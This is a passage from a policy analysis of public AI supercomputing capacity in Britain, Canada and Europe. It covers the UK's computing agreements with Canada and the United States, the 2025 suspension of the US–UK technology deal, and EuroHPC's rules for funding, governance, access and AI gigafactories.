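Germany and Italy normally require project leaders in their national competitions to work at an institution in the country. EuroHPC awards its own share of JUPITER and Leonardo under different rules. France gives academics and companies free computing time for open research if they publish the results, and project leaders generally need to be based in France. Japan has separate tracks for companies on Fugaku, and companies can buy time on ABCI.

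Governments also reserve computing time for themselves. The UK government's roadmap guarantees capacity on AIRR to the AI Security Institute and Sovereign AI, which each decide how to use it, but gives no percentage for either. The government also plans to use AIRR to respond quickly to public health and security emergencies. A foreign partner would have to compete with these uses for time on AIRR.

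### Why governments want their own

A country is least likely to get time on another country's computer during an emergency. In 2020, before its Fugaku supercomputer was fully open, Japan used it for COVID-19 research, simulating how droplets spread and searching for possible drugs. Because Japan had its own machine, it did not have to ask another government to interrupt its research.

In March 2020 the White House helped set up a consortium of laboratories, universities and companies that donated computing time for COVID-19 research. British and Swiss centres later joined. The members could give time away only because they controlled their own machines, and a country without any would have depended on their goodwill.

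Control over sensitive data, such as the blood-test results used on Isambard-AI, is a separate argument for building domestically. ISED's definition of sovereignty for the Canadian project covers data, operations and decisions about use. Canadian organisations must own the core equipment or control it by contract, with limits on any foreign party's power to cut off access. According to Hemmadi, bidders must give priority to keeping data in Canada, but ISED doesn't absolutely require it.

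Building a supercomputer also trains the people who will run the next one. Britain plans a network of national supercomputing centres to prepare datasets, write software and support users, and has named Edinburgh as the first. A country that only borrowed computing time from others would train users but far fewer engineers, and it would have little to offer in exchange.

The economic case for national ownership is less certain. According to Salmon, a government-commissioned study estimates that Britain's AI computing investments will return £6 for every £1 of public money. That supports spending on computing in general, but it could equally justify renting machines or buying time from an ally. Showing that ownership is worth the money would require comparing it with those alternatives.

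British ministers define sovereignty as the ability to act independently "where it matters most", not as self-sufficiency, and their roadmap includes partnerships with other countries to gain access to types of machine that Britain lacks. This seems sensible, although it leaves open how much capacity Britain needs at home. A secure machine for health records and emergency work could be much smaller than one intended for every AI researcher in the country.

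### Why owning a machine is not enough

Nearly all of these computers depend on American chips. Britain buys from Nvidia, Intel and AMD, which protects it if one of them runs short, but not if the US government restricts exports by all three. Japan is a partial exception because Fujitsu designed the processors for the Fugaku supercomputer. But a Taiwanese factory made them, and Fugaku's successor will use Nvidia GPUs.

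Relying on a foreign supplier still carries less immediate risk than relying on a foreign host. A foreign government can close an account on its machine overnight, but chips already installed in Bristol would keep working. Problems would come later, with spare parts, software updates and the next purchase. ISED asks bidders how Canadian experts will be able to inspect changes to software and firmware, the code built into the hardware. It also requires a plan for managing foreign supply risks, which can reduce the problem but can't give Canada a domestic source of GPUs.

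Seven separate national programmes also repeat a lot of work. Each needs a building, power and specialists, who are scarce everywhere. In 2025 the British government described its public machines as fragmented and often oversubscribed, with most due to reach the end of their lives within 18 months. Seven countries that plan separately can have the same problem of too many small, ageing systems. Some duplication is useful because a fault or cyberattack at one centre doesn't stop work at the others, but a second machine of the same kind adds less than access to a different one.

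A small national machine also limits the size of any one project. Canada's pool could not run a job on 5,000 H100s even if the Alliance cancelled every other award. Canadian researchers could try for time on JUPITER or Aurora, but building a machine at home won't lift the limit before 2028.

### How far behind private companies they are

To reach its 2030 target, AIRR would need about 109,000 chips of the type used in Isambard-AI (5,448 × 20). Amazon and Anthropic's New Carlisle site already had the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100s in 2026, more than six times as many.

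Solstice would come closer to New Carlisle, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each does roughly two and a half times the work of an H100 in training, so together they would equal about 250,000 H100s, a little over a third of New Carlisle's total. No other public machine in the table, built or planned, has a published chip count near Solstice's.

Bell Canada plans a 1.2-gigawatt AI site in Saskatchewan at a cost of C$52.5 billion, according to Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026). That is 59 times what the Canadian government is offering for its public supercomputer. The government doesn't intend to match such projects with public machines. In its November 2026 budget, it promised Canadian AI companies access to 500 megawatts of computing, mainly by attracting private investors with financial guarantees and advance purchase commitments.

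Estimates of national demand need some caution. Salmon reports that the consultancy Technopolis puts current British demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031. Meeting current demand would take about 4 million H100s running all year, or more than five sites the size of New Carlisle, which seems very high for one country. Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of Britain's demand for advanced computing. But Isambard-AI and Dawn together can supply at most 57 million GPU hours, around 0.15% of the estimated H100-hours, so the two estimates can't be measuring the same demand. Technopolis's survey probably drew heavily on people who already use national machines, which may explain some of the difference.

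National machines matter much more to universities. Technopolis found that these machines provide just under a third of the compute academics use. Most academic projects don't need a site anywhere near the size of New Carlisle, and a 10,000-hour award can be enough to test an idea.

Britain, Canada, Japan, France, Germany and Italy would not close the gap by pooling their hardware without America's either. Their GPUs in the table equal about 44,000 H100s, adjusting roughly for the speed of each type. JUPITER accounts for more than half of that. The total, which leaves out Fugaku and many smaller machines, is about 6% of New Carlisle's.

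## The UK's agreements with Canada and the United States

Britain has signed agreements on AI computing with Canada and the United States. They cost far less than a joint machine because nobody has to buy anything, but none of them includes the number of GPU hours either side will get.

### The 2024 memorandum with Canada

Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, signed the memorandum on AI computing with François-Philippe Champagne in Ottawa on 30 January 2024. According to *Canada and U.K. are allies, not rivals, on AI* (Hemmadi, 2024), Donelan's main reason for sharing was that companies such as Meta were investing so much in computing that no government could compete. Champagne hoped the deal would attract companies that supply AI infrastructure.

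Britain had promised £1.7 billion for new supercomputers, about 70 times the C$40 million that Canada's AI strategy had for research computing. Canada therefore had more to gain than Britain from shared access, and very little computing power to lend.

The governments make a definite promise in only one of the memorandum's four areas, skills and training, where they agree to share information. In the other three, they are "exploring" access to computing and ways to reduce its environmental impact, and "examining" opportunities for joint research.

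The signatories left "resource commitments and timing" to later work, according to the UK government's published text. They did not say who would do that work or by when. The memorandum has no exit clause, but one is hardly necessary because the memorandum creates no legal or financial obligations.

The UK government's press release, which said that the countries would explore a "new shared resource" for joint AI research, was more ambitious than the text of the agreement. Ministers were still working out how the collaboration would operate, and Canadian scientists could not yet apply to take part.

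### A promise of time on AIRR

On 20 May 2024 the two governments made a much more specific promise when they announced a partnership between their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The British institute "will share" its priority allocation on AIRR with its Canadian counterpart for their joint research, according to the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024).

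This promise was fairly easy to keep. The British institute could bring Canadian colleagues into a project that used its guaranteed share of AIRR, without opening the public calls to foreign applicants. A joint safety study led by the institute could also meet AIRR's rule that projects must take place in Britain and aim to benefit the country.

The British and Canadian governments didn't publish the size of the allocation, so a share of it could have been a few thousand GPU hours or several million. The Canadian institute could use the time only for work with the British one. The Canadian institute was still being planned, and the governments said they would settle more of the details once Canada had announced what it would look like. They also promised to share "their respective computational resources" but did not name a Canadian machine.

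Two and a half years after the promise, there is no public evidence that the Canadian institute has used any of this computing time, and neither government appears to have published usage figures. Some work may have gone unreported, since safety researchers often test models that companies want to keep confidential.

The institutes did work together on the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The British institute launched it in July 2025, and the Canadian institute contributed C$1 million of a total of C$29 million, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. The fund offers researchers computing resources as well as grants. The UK government lists Amazon's cloud business among the backers, so at least some of the computing probably comes from the American company and not from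 AIRR.

### What the computing centres agreed

The University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, EPCC, signed a memorandum with the Digital Research Alliance of Canada in early November 2025, 21 months after the ministers met in Ottawa. Both organisations provide computing themselves. EPCC (2025) presents the agreement as a way to build on the 2024 memorandum, with a programme of knowledge exchange in 2026.

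The two organisations plan to compare how they give researchers and companies access to their machines. They will also compare secure data environments, which let scientists analyse sensitive records without taking copies away. Members of each organisation will be able to join the other's review committees and expert panels, but neither side gets any machine time.

They also want to improve their schedulers, the software that decides which job runs next and on which chips. If a researcher submits a job that needs 1,000 GPUs at once, the scheduler has to keep chips free as smaller jobs finish until it has collected all 1,000. Those expensive chips sit idle in the meantime unless the scheduler can find short jobs that will finish before the big one is ready to start.

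If better scheduling put an extra 5% of Isambard-AI's capacity to work, its users would gain about 2.4 million GPU hours a year, more than twice the largest award in the November 2025 call. The same improvement across the Alliance's pool would give Canadians about 700,000 H100-hours. The 5% is only an illustration, and neither organisation has reported such a gain. Still, good advice on scheduling could be more useful to Canada than a small block of hours in Bristol, and it would require almost nothing from the British side.

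Exchanging reviewers could also be useful later. Before a country lets a partner decide who uses part of its machine, it will want to know how the partner judges applications, and reviewers who have sat on the partner's panels can explain that.

In December 2025, as Canada prepared to announce this agreement, Evan Solomon said that the country's planned supercomputer would put Canadian research first. Britain applies much the same principle to AIRR, but Solomon's remark meant that British scientists could not count on getting hours in return once the new machine was running. Canada was also considering an EU offer that would give Canadian researchers actual computing time. Osman notes that Britain was already a member of the European programme.

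### The Technology Prosperity Deal

Donald Trump and Keir Starmer, then British prime minister, signed the US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* contains the full text, which covers computing in much more detail than Britain's memorandum with Canada.

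British and American science agencies were to set up joint research programmes on subjects such as biotechnology, cancer, rare diseases and fusion energy. They would develop models and datasets together, partly through joint funding. The teams would apply for computing time through the existing peer-review processes at AIRR and its American counterpart, NAIRR. The British science department planned to update its partnership with the US Department of Energy, which owns the most powerful American public machines, to include "compute collaboration".

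Using existing peer review lets each government keep control of its own machines and avoids the need for a new panel, but it doesn't reserve any hours for joint work. NAIRR is for researchers at US institutions and AIRR is for projects in the UK, so a transatlantic team would probably have to split its request between the two. If each application had a one-in-three chance and the decisions were independent, the team would have a one-in-nine chance of getting both halves. A joint call with a single panel would solve this. The two governments left room for joint funding calls, but did not say that these would include computing time.

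The agreements were vaguer about data. They named subjects for joint datasets but set no rules on where the data would be stored, who would own it, or who could keep using it if an agreement ended. For cancer records, those questions would probably take longer to settle than the computing arrangements.

The UK-US Technology Prosperity Deal has no legal force and doesn't commit either government to spend money. The large sums that ministers announced alongside it were private investment. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Google promised £31 billion, mostly for AI infrastructure in Britain. Commercial data centres sell their computing time, so universities would have to pay to use them. In the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025),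 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, described the deal partly as a way of "exporting" American technology.

Either government can end the deal by giving written notice. If they can't agree on a date, it ends 180 days after the notice. On paper, this is quite generous to researchers. A team in the middle of a six-month award on Isambard-AI could expect to finish, and one that had just started a twelve-month award would get about half its time.

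The clause on how the deal starts turned out to be much more important. The deal "becomes operative" alongside "substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a separate US–UK agreement of May 2025 on tariffs and trade. The governments did not define "substantive progress", so either could decide that there had not been enough.

### How Washington suspended the deal

The US government stopped work on the deal less than three months after the signing. The *New York Times* was first to report the decision, according to TechInformed, and officials confirmed it on 15 December 2025. Kratsios had called the deal "game-changing" in September. On 16 December he wrote on X that Britain had to make "substantial progress" in trade talks before work could resume, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*.

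The United States wanted Britain to change its rules on food safety, farm products and industrial goods, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025), and officials suggested that it suspended the agreement to get concessions. It also objected to British online safety rules and to the digital services tax, which takes 2% of what large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. The last two affect technology companies, but none of the complaints was about supercomputers or joint research.

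The two governments were still cooperating on other trade matters. Two weeks earlier they had agreed in principle on a medicines deal, with lower American tariffs in return for higher British spending on new drugs, and they had planned more trade talks for 2026. The US government seems to have chosen to stop the technology deal because Britain wanted it and because stopping it would do the US little harm.

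The requirement to give 180 days' notice before ending the deal did not protect Britain. If the United States had given notice in mid-December, the deal should have continued until mid-June 2026. Instead, the United States suspended the work without ending the deal, and the text has no rule about suspension. The clause on when the deal became operative also gave the United States a ready justification. The six-month deadline for setting up a ministerial working group did not help Britain either, because it ran from the date the deal became operative, and the United States could argue that the deal never had.

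In January 2024 the UK paused trade talks with Canada, partly over agriculture, but Donelan still signed the computing memorandum with Canada a week later. Neither the Canadian nor the American agreement is legally binding, so legal force can't explain why the Canadian one survived a dispute over farming and the American one didn't. British and Canadian ministers had kept computing separate from trade, whereas the American deal made one conditional on the other. The United States also had far more computing to withhold.

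### Where it stands now

British ministers have avoided saying that the deal is suspended. When an MP asked in January 2026 whether it was, Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, replied that Britain looked forward to "resuming work" (Parallel Parliament, *Trade Agreements*, 2026). In another answer that month, also on Parallel Parliament, he described the memorandum as a "political and policy-level understanding".

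Some work restarted in February, when officials began discussing civil nuclear technology and a joint summit on fusion, according to CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-UK Trade Relations* (2026), written for the US Congress, also mentions only nuclear work as having resumed. In May, Lentini and Adam's *UK-US Economic Prosperity Deal One-Year Progress Review* (2026), written for the transatlantic business group BritishAmerican Business, found the same. Most of the other work had been on hold for months.

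In April ministers were still discussing "future governance and delivery timelines" with the Americans, according to Parallel Parliament. On 5 June the government answered an MP's question about its progress on the working group by saying that ministerial-level discussions were continuing, without mentioning the group (UK Parliament, *Trade Agreements*, 2026). The same day Peter Kyle, the business and trade secretary, proposed a technology partnership with the EU similar to the American one (Martuscelli, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*, 2026).

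Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July. Burnham's government has said it is willing to discuss the digital services tax with Washington, and campaigners have urged it not to give up the tax for a trade deal. In late October 2026, Kirkwood described the technology deal as partly revived, with the tax and the online safety rules still in dispute.

Neither government appears to have announced any computing time on AIRR or NAIRR under the deal, so that part of it probably never started. Scientists lost less than the headlines suggested, because UK researchers can still apply for time on Frontier and Aurora through INCITE, which doesn't depend on the deal.

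The two governments have also kept working together on military AI. In September 2026 they announced a partnership on AI and autonomous systems between Britain's Ministry of Defence and the US Department of Defense, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). The trade disputes were still unresolved, so Washington was evidently willing to keep them separate from cooperation it valued.

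### Are non-binding agreements worth signing?

The usual argument for memoranda is that they are quick. Ministers can sign one without passing a law or finding money, whereas a treaty can take years. *Building a True Trusted Trade Partnership with the United Kingdom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a similar choice in trade policy. The Trump administration announces deals sector by sector as it agrees them. Earlier administrations usually held out for comprehensive agreements, which were slow and cumbersome but which both sides could enforce.

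Supporters also argue that these agreements build working ties. Ritchie Somerville, EPCC's deputy director, said that the centre-to-centre agreement followed 18 months of "productive engagement" under the 2024 memorandum, in which the two sides quickly found subjects where they could learn from each other. David Tweddell of the Digital Research Alliance said much the same. Both have an interest in praising their own project, but their organisations later signed a more practical agreement, which is reasonable evidence that the contacts were real. Progress was not especially quick, as it took 21 months to get from a memorandum about exploring access to one about exchanging knowledge.

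The Economic Prosperity Deal is a better test of what such agreements can do, because it is also non-binding and parts of it have worked. Beef is the clearest success. Each government agreed to let in 13,000 tonnes of the other's beef on better terms. The US had until 1 January 2026 to open its quota and published it on 31 December, and the first British shipment arrived in March. On steel, by contrast, the governments agreed only to negotiate an alternative to the US tariffs. The US later promised a quota but set no date for it, according to the Congressional Research Service. British steel still faced a 25% tariff in July 2026.

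Beef may have been easier than steel, which is a more sensitive industry in the United States. Lentini and Adam think the deal worked best where both governments made a subject a priority, defined it clearly and saw a benefit for themselves. The beef agreement also set a number and a deadline, and officials then wrote the number into each country's customs rules. After that, British farmers were relying on an American regulation, which is considerably firmer than a memorandum.

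Governments could do the same with computing. UKRI could reserve a million GPU hours a year on Isambard-AI for teams with a Canadian partner. That is about 2% of the machine, and about half of what UKRI already sets aside each year for its research fellows. The Digital Research Alliance could set aside a million H100-hours for teams with a British partner. This would take about 7% of its current pool, so Canada might reasonably ask to start with less. Neither country would need a treaty, because both already decide who gets time on their own machines.

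A reserved block would still depend on the goodwill of the machine's owner. A legally binding agreement would help protect access through ordinary changes of government or budget, but perhaps not against a government determined to use access as leverage. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on any European country that introduced a digital services tax, and said the tariff would override existing trade deals, including signed ones.

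The December 2025 suspension did little damage to research because no scientists depended on the deal yet. It would have been much worse for a hospital halfway through training a cancer model on an American machine, because the memorandum would have given it no right to finish.

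## How EuroHPC buys and shares supercomputers

EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, gives its members firmer rights than Britain's memoranda do because it operates under EU law. Its main regulation, from 2021, is on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. EuroHPC is based in Luxembourg and has a mandate until the end of 2033. France, Germany and Italy belong to it as EU members, and some non-EU countries, including Britain and Switzerland, have also joined.

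A country can leave EuroHPC with six months' notice, about as much as the US–UK technology deal promised on paper, but it must still meet obligations that EuroHPC approved before the notice. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can reduce or suspend EU funding if the other members don't pay their share.

### Who pays for a machine and who owns it

The EU shares EuroHPC's costs with the countries that have joined it, known as participating states. A January 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, raised the EU's maximum contribution from €3.08 billion to €4.12 billion. Together, the participating states must at least match the EU's contribution. Some of the money pays for research grants, training and networks rather than machines.

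The EU pays up to half of the purchase and running costs of high-end machines, which perform at least 10¹⁸ calculations a second, a level known as exascale. It pays at most 35% for mid-range machines, which can be up to ten times slower. The host country pays the rest, sometimes with partners.

EuroHPC owns its high-end machines outright, even though the host country pays for at least half of each. It co-owns mid-range machines with the countries that helped buy them. After at least five years, EuroHPC can transfer a high-end machine to the host country, which must pay for its remaining value. That value is probably low, since the chips are old by then.

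### How a computing centre becomes a host

EuroHPC publishes a call describing the machine it wants. Computing centres apply to host it, with an estimate of the running costs and a written commitment from their government to pay whatever the EU does not. Independent experts assess each centre's building, security, network links and experience with similar machines. EuroHPC's governing board, which includes the Commission and every participating state, then chooses among the applicants.

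The winning centre becomes the hosting entity, which houses and runs the machine. The centre signs a hosting agreement before EuroHPC looks for a manufacturer. Under that agreement, it must give EuroHPC's users their share of the computing time at an agreed quality of service, and the EU's Court of Justice can rule on disputes.

Only EU members can host a machine. A country that hosts a large one generally has to wait five years after being selected before it can compete to host the next generation, which stops the strongest centres from winning every time.

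Several countries can also host a machine together. France leads a group with the Netherlands and Greece to host Alice Recoque, an exascale machine near Paris, according to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. The three countries divide their share of the computing time among themselves. More countries can join such a group later if the Commission agrees, but their money doesn't reduce the EU's share of the time.

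### How the governing board votes

The board tries to reach consensus and votes only if that fails. The Commission always has 50% of the votes. The rules for the other 50% depend on the decision:

| Decision | Who holds the other 50% | What it takes to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Access rules, fees and new members | All participating states, equally | The Commission and at least half of the states' votes |
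| Which centre hosts a machine | EU members only | The Commission and 55% of EU members, with 65% of their population |
| Tenders for a machine and its later transfer | The states paying for it, in proportion | 75% of all votes |

Every decision needs the Commission's support, but the Commission can't decide anything alone. It and Germany each have 50% of the votes on tenders for JUPITER, the exascale machine in Germany, so either can block a tender. When a group of countries hosts a machine, a country that pays more than half of the group's contribution has more than 25% of all votes and can block a tender by itself. The Commission also has 50% of the votes on mid-range machines, although the EU pays no more than 35% of their cost.

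Small countries have more influence over access than over other decisions. Malta's vote on the rules for using the EU's share of JUPITER counts as much as Germany's. Absent members count towards the total, so staying away has the same effect as voting no.

### Dividing up JUPITER

JUPITER has a budget of €500 million. EuroHPC provides €250 million, and the German research ministry and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia provide €125 million each, according to insideHPC's *EuroHPC and Forschungszentrum Jülich in Hosting Agreement for Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER* (2022). The budget covers the machine and an expected six years of operation, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Europe’s Exascale Supercomputer in Its Starting Blocks*.

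Buying, installing and maintaining JUPITER accounts for €273 million of its €500 million cost, according to MaX, a European centre for materials research software. The remaining €227 million or so, about 45%, is mostly for electricity and other running costs. A government that budgeted only for the hardware and its maintenance would therefore cover little more than half the total.

Computing time follows the money:

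EU share of time = €250 million ÷ €500 million = 50%

JUPITER has about 24,000 GPUs, so it can supply at most 210 million GPU hours a year (24,000 × 8,760). EuroHPC and Germany each award half of those hours, or about 105 million. Each half is more than twice what Britain's Isambard-AI can supply in a year. But training Grok 4 took more than twice as many GPU hours as EuroHPC's yearly share of JUPITER.

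Over six years, the €500 million comes to about €0.40 per GPU hour if the machine runs constantly, or €0.50 if it is busy 80% of the time. Renting an H100 costs $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. The comparison somewhat favours JUPITER, because rental prices also have to cover the company's profit and the hours when its chips go unrented. Even so, a large public machine that is nearly always busy appears to be a cheap way to supply researchers with computing power.

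Germany awards its half of JUPITER through the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, which has its own peer review and charges nothing, according to slides from the Jülich Supercomputing Centre. Helmholtz's *Gauss AI Compute Competition for JUPITER use starts* (2025) describes a separate competition that the Gauss Centre runs for AI projects. A scientist in Munich can therefore apply for either half, while one in Milan can normally apply only for the EU's half.

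The EU's half of the computing time has no national quotas. The board has to monitor how much time each country's researchers receive, and can offer training and support to those who get very little. Every January, hosting centres send the board an audited report on how their machines were used.

When JUPITER started work, its main early projects included 18 from the German side and 15 from EuroHPC, according to Bode. Only one institution, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, had projects on both sides. These numbers don't show how computing time was divided, since one large project can use more of it than ten small ones.

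### How researchers and companies apply

Applicants for the EU's share must live, work or have a base in the EU or in a country associated with the relevant EU programmes. Their nationality doesn't matter. The board can also admit users from elsewhere if it considers this in the EU's interest.

Most scientists who need a lot of computing time use Regular Access, which lasts for one year. EuroHPC accepts proposals continuously but reviews them in batches after fixed cut-off dates, and successful teams get onto a machine within four months of the cut-off, according to EuroHPC JU. It announced decisions for two recent rounds at the end of July 2025 and the end of February 2026. With rounds about seven months apart, a team that just misses a cut-off could wait most of a year for access.

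Extreme Scale Access is for projects that can show they need a very large amount of computing time and can use it well. They can apply for JUPITER or for the next three most powerful machines, which are in Finland, Italy and Spain. The deadlines in 2026 were 27 April and 19 October, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale Access call*.

Smaller awards are much quicker to get. Development Access is for adapting software to a machine, and Benchmark Access is for testing how well it runs there. Both have monthly deadlines, and EuroHPC JU gives teams access within two or three weeks. Under EuroHPC JU's Benchmark rules, a researcher's second proposal in a month waits behind other applicants' proposals.

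Independent experts review proposals for the larger awards. EuroHPC's page *Access to EuroHPC Systems* shows that it has also set up a route for AI and other data-intensive work. Its AI factories, which are computing centres with extra support for AI, have their own calls.

Comparing awards takes some care because EuroHPC generally counts node hours. A node is one server in a supercomputer. Each GPU node on Vega in Slovenia has four GPUs, so an hour on one equals four GPU hours.

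Universities and other public users pay nothing for computing time. Small and medium-sized companies can get free time to develop their own products, and larger companies can get it for research funded by the main EU programmes. Everyone who gets free computing time must share what they learn, except small and medium-sized companies developing their own products. Other commercial users pay market prices and can use at most 20% of the EU's share. On JUPITER that is about 21 million GPU hours a year, or a tenth of the machine's capacity.

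The EU can also request direct access, without competition, for projects it considers essential for emergencies, security or defence, and EuroHPC's director must grant it. The regulation required EuroHPC to "focus on civilian applications" until the January 2026 amendment removed those words. Ordinary researchers therefore face the same risk of interruption as those using Britain's AIRR.

### Twelve machines or fourteen?

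EuroHPC has 11 supercomputers that researchers can use now and has bought a twelfth, Alice Recoque. Its own count rose from 11 in September 2025 (EuroHPC JU, 2025) to 12 that December (EuroHPC JU, 2025), after it signed the contract for Alice Recoque. A list by Ducznal has 14 because it also includes planned machines in Ireland and Hungary. None of these counts includes EuroHPC's quantum computers.

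| Machine | Country | GPUs | World rank, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | Germany | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200s | 5 |
| LUMI | Finland | AMD Instinct | 11 |
| Leonardo | Italy | 13,824 Nvidia A100s | 13 |
| MareNostrum 5 | Spain | Nvidia Hopper and GB200 | 18 |
| Daedalus | Greece | Nvidia GH200s | 34 |
| Arrhenius | Sweden | 1,528 Nvidia GH200s | 45 |
| MeluXina | Luxembourg | Nvidia A100s | 190 |
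| Karolina | Czechia | Nvidia A100s | 266 |
| Discoverer | Bulgaria | 32 Nvidia H200s | 339 |
| Deucalion | Portugal | 132 Nvidia A100s | 377 |
| Vega | Slovenia | 240 Nvidia A100s | 389 |
| Alice Recoque | France | AMD MI430X | Due in 2027 |
| CASPIr | Ireland | Not yet bought | In preparation |
| Levente | Hungary | Not yet bought | In preparation |

The number of machines is a poor measure of capacity for AI. JUPITER has 100 times as many GPUs as Vega, and JUPITER's are a generation newer.

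### From simulation to AI factories

Several of the older machines suit simulation much better than AI. Deucalion has more than 2,100 nodes with ordinary processors and only 33 with GPUs. Bulgaria's Discoverer has 1,128 ordinary nodes and 32 GPUs.

The EU's own rules were part of the problem. The 2021 regulation did not allow EuroHPC to offer computing and services tailored to training large AI models, according to the European Parliament's *EuroHPC initiative for start-ups to boost European leadership in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. It also allowed only one upgrade per machine, costing no more than 30% of the original price, and such an upgrade wouldn't have made Deucalion a good AI machine.

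In September 2023 the Commission promised to open EuroHPC's machines to AI start-ups. An amendment that took effect in July 2024 lets EuroHPC buy machines designed for AI, with the EU paying up to half of the purchase and running costs. EuroHPC can also upgrade some existing machines for AI, according to EuroHPC JU (2024).

An AI factory combines a machine like this with a single office where start-ups, small firms and scientists can get help. By July 2026 the EU had 19 of them. EuroHPC JU has also announced the selection of 13 "antennas", which support AI users in their own countries and give them access to an AI factory's machine elsewhere. An antenna is much cheaper than a new supercomputer and might be enough for a small country with few large AI projects.

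The hardware has improved too. Discoverer's H200s are far newer than the rest of the machine, and MareNostrum 5 has added recent Nvidia chips. An upgrade to Leonardo, called LISA, entered the world rankings as a separate system in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

### Is EuroHPC too slow?

Buying a machine through EuroHPC takes years. In June 2022, the board chose Jülich to host JUPITER, and the centre expected to start operating it in 2024. JUPITER was inaugurated in September 2025, 39 months after the decision. It ranked fourth in the world at the time and fifth by November 2026.

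The order of the steps explains some of the delay. EuroHPC has to choose a host, sign the hosting agreement, run a tender and wait for delivery, and the host often has to put up a building. Choosing the manufacturer late does let EuroHPC avoid committing to particular chips at the start. Alice Recoque, for example, will use a type of AMD chip that was not available when JUPITER opened.

EuroHPC has done more to simplify applications than to speed up purchases. It has launched a single website for the EU's supercomputing services, and in November 2026 it held its *User Forum Webinar* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) to explain the AI factory calls and how it evaluates proposals. New applicants still have to choose among several routes, each with its own deadlines and machines. The short trial awards probably help more than the website, because a team can test its software within weeks and then make a better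 case for a large award.

### How gigafactories change the model

The EU's planned AI gigafactories are so expensive that EuroHPC can't buy them the way it bought JUPITER. In 2025 the Commission wanted each to have more than 100,000 advanced chips, compared with about 25,000 in the largest AI factory. It estimated that each would cost €3 billion to €5 billion, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025). Five at the top price would cost the public €25 billion, six times EuroHPC's entire EU budget.

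Private companies will therefore pay for most of it. Under the January 2026 amendment, the EU can cover up to 17% of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and one or more participating states must at least match that. A private consortium pays the rest, along with all the running costs. If the equipment cost €4 billion and the states paid no more than the minimum, the bill would look like this:

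| Who pays | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EU | €680 million | 17% |
| Participating states | €680 million | 17% |
| Private consortium | €2.64 billion, plus running costs | 66% |

The EU can contribute in two ways. It can help buy the equipment, in which case EuroHPC owns the EU-funded part for at least five years, or it can commit to buying computing time of the same value over at least five years. Under the first call, EuroHPC and the participating states will buy computing time together from a private data centre, without owning a share of its chips.

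This spares governments from running the machine and replacing it when it gets old. But they will own nothing when the contract ends, and the price of the time has to help cover electricity and staff, so the EU's 17% will probably buy somewhat less than 17% of the machine's hours.

Researchers could still get more time than they do now. If the EU bought 15% of a site with 100,000 chips, EuroHPC could award about 131 million GPU hours a year. That is a quarter more than its half of JUPITER provides, and the chips would be faster. Public bodies, small firms and EU-funded research projects would use that time free of charge, and the EU could give some of it to European teams building large open AI models.

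The amendment also requires a gigafactory to be in the EU, and the organisation leading its consortium to be headquartered there and under European control. Foreign companies can join, subject to security restrictions, and a chipmaker can be a member if there are safeguards against conflicts of interest. The consortium runs the site, but it needs approval from a committee of its public funders before it changes owners, moves critical assets out of the EU or sells access to foreign customers who pose security concerns.

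This lets governments veto the worst outcomes while providing a third of the money or less, but it gives them no say in daily operations. The EU and Germany decide who gets every hour on JUPITER, while the private owners of a gigafactory can sell roughly two-thirds of its time to the highest-paying customers.

### The call that closed in November 2026

The European Commission said it planned to open the call for AI gigafactories in the first quarter of 2026. The call opened on 30 July, as reported in Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026), and closed on 12 November. EuroHPC is now evaluating the bids and expects to choose the winners by early 2027. An informal round before the call drew 77 non-binding proposals for up to seven places.

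Eighteen EU countries, including France, Germany and Italy, have agreed to buy time jointly with EuroHPC. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* sets out the money, and ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* gives the number of chips each site needs. The table uses 25,000 chips for the largest existing AI factory:

| | Smaller sites | Larger sites |
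|---|---|---|
| Maximum number | 4 | 3 |
| EU money per site, phase one | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, phase two | Up to €400 million more | Up to €800 million more |
| Chips, phase one | About 25,000 | About 50,000 |
| Chips, phase two | About 75,000 | About 100,000 |

The EU contributes at most €5 billion, which the participating states match, for a public total of up to €10 billion. If the EU's €5 billion covers 17% of the cost, it would support about €29 billion of equipment, which is consistent with the Commission's hope of attracting at least €20 billion in private investment.

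Only about €1 billion of this is firm, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. That matches the EU's maximum for phase one (4 × €100 million + 3 × €200 million). The other €4 billion belongs to phase two. If phase two never happened, Europe would have seven sites with between one and two times as many chips as its largest AI factory, well short of the 100,000 that the Commission originally wanted.

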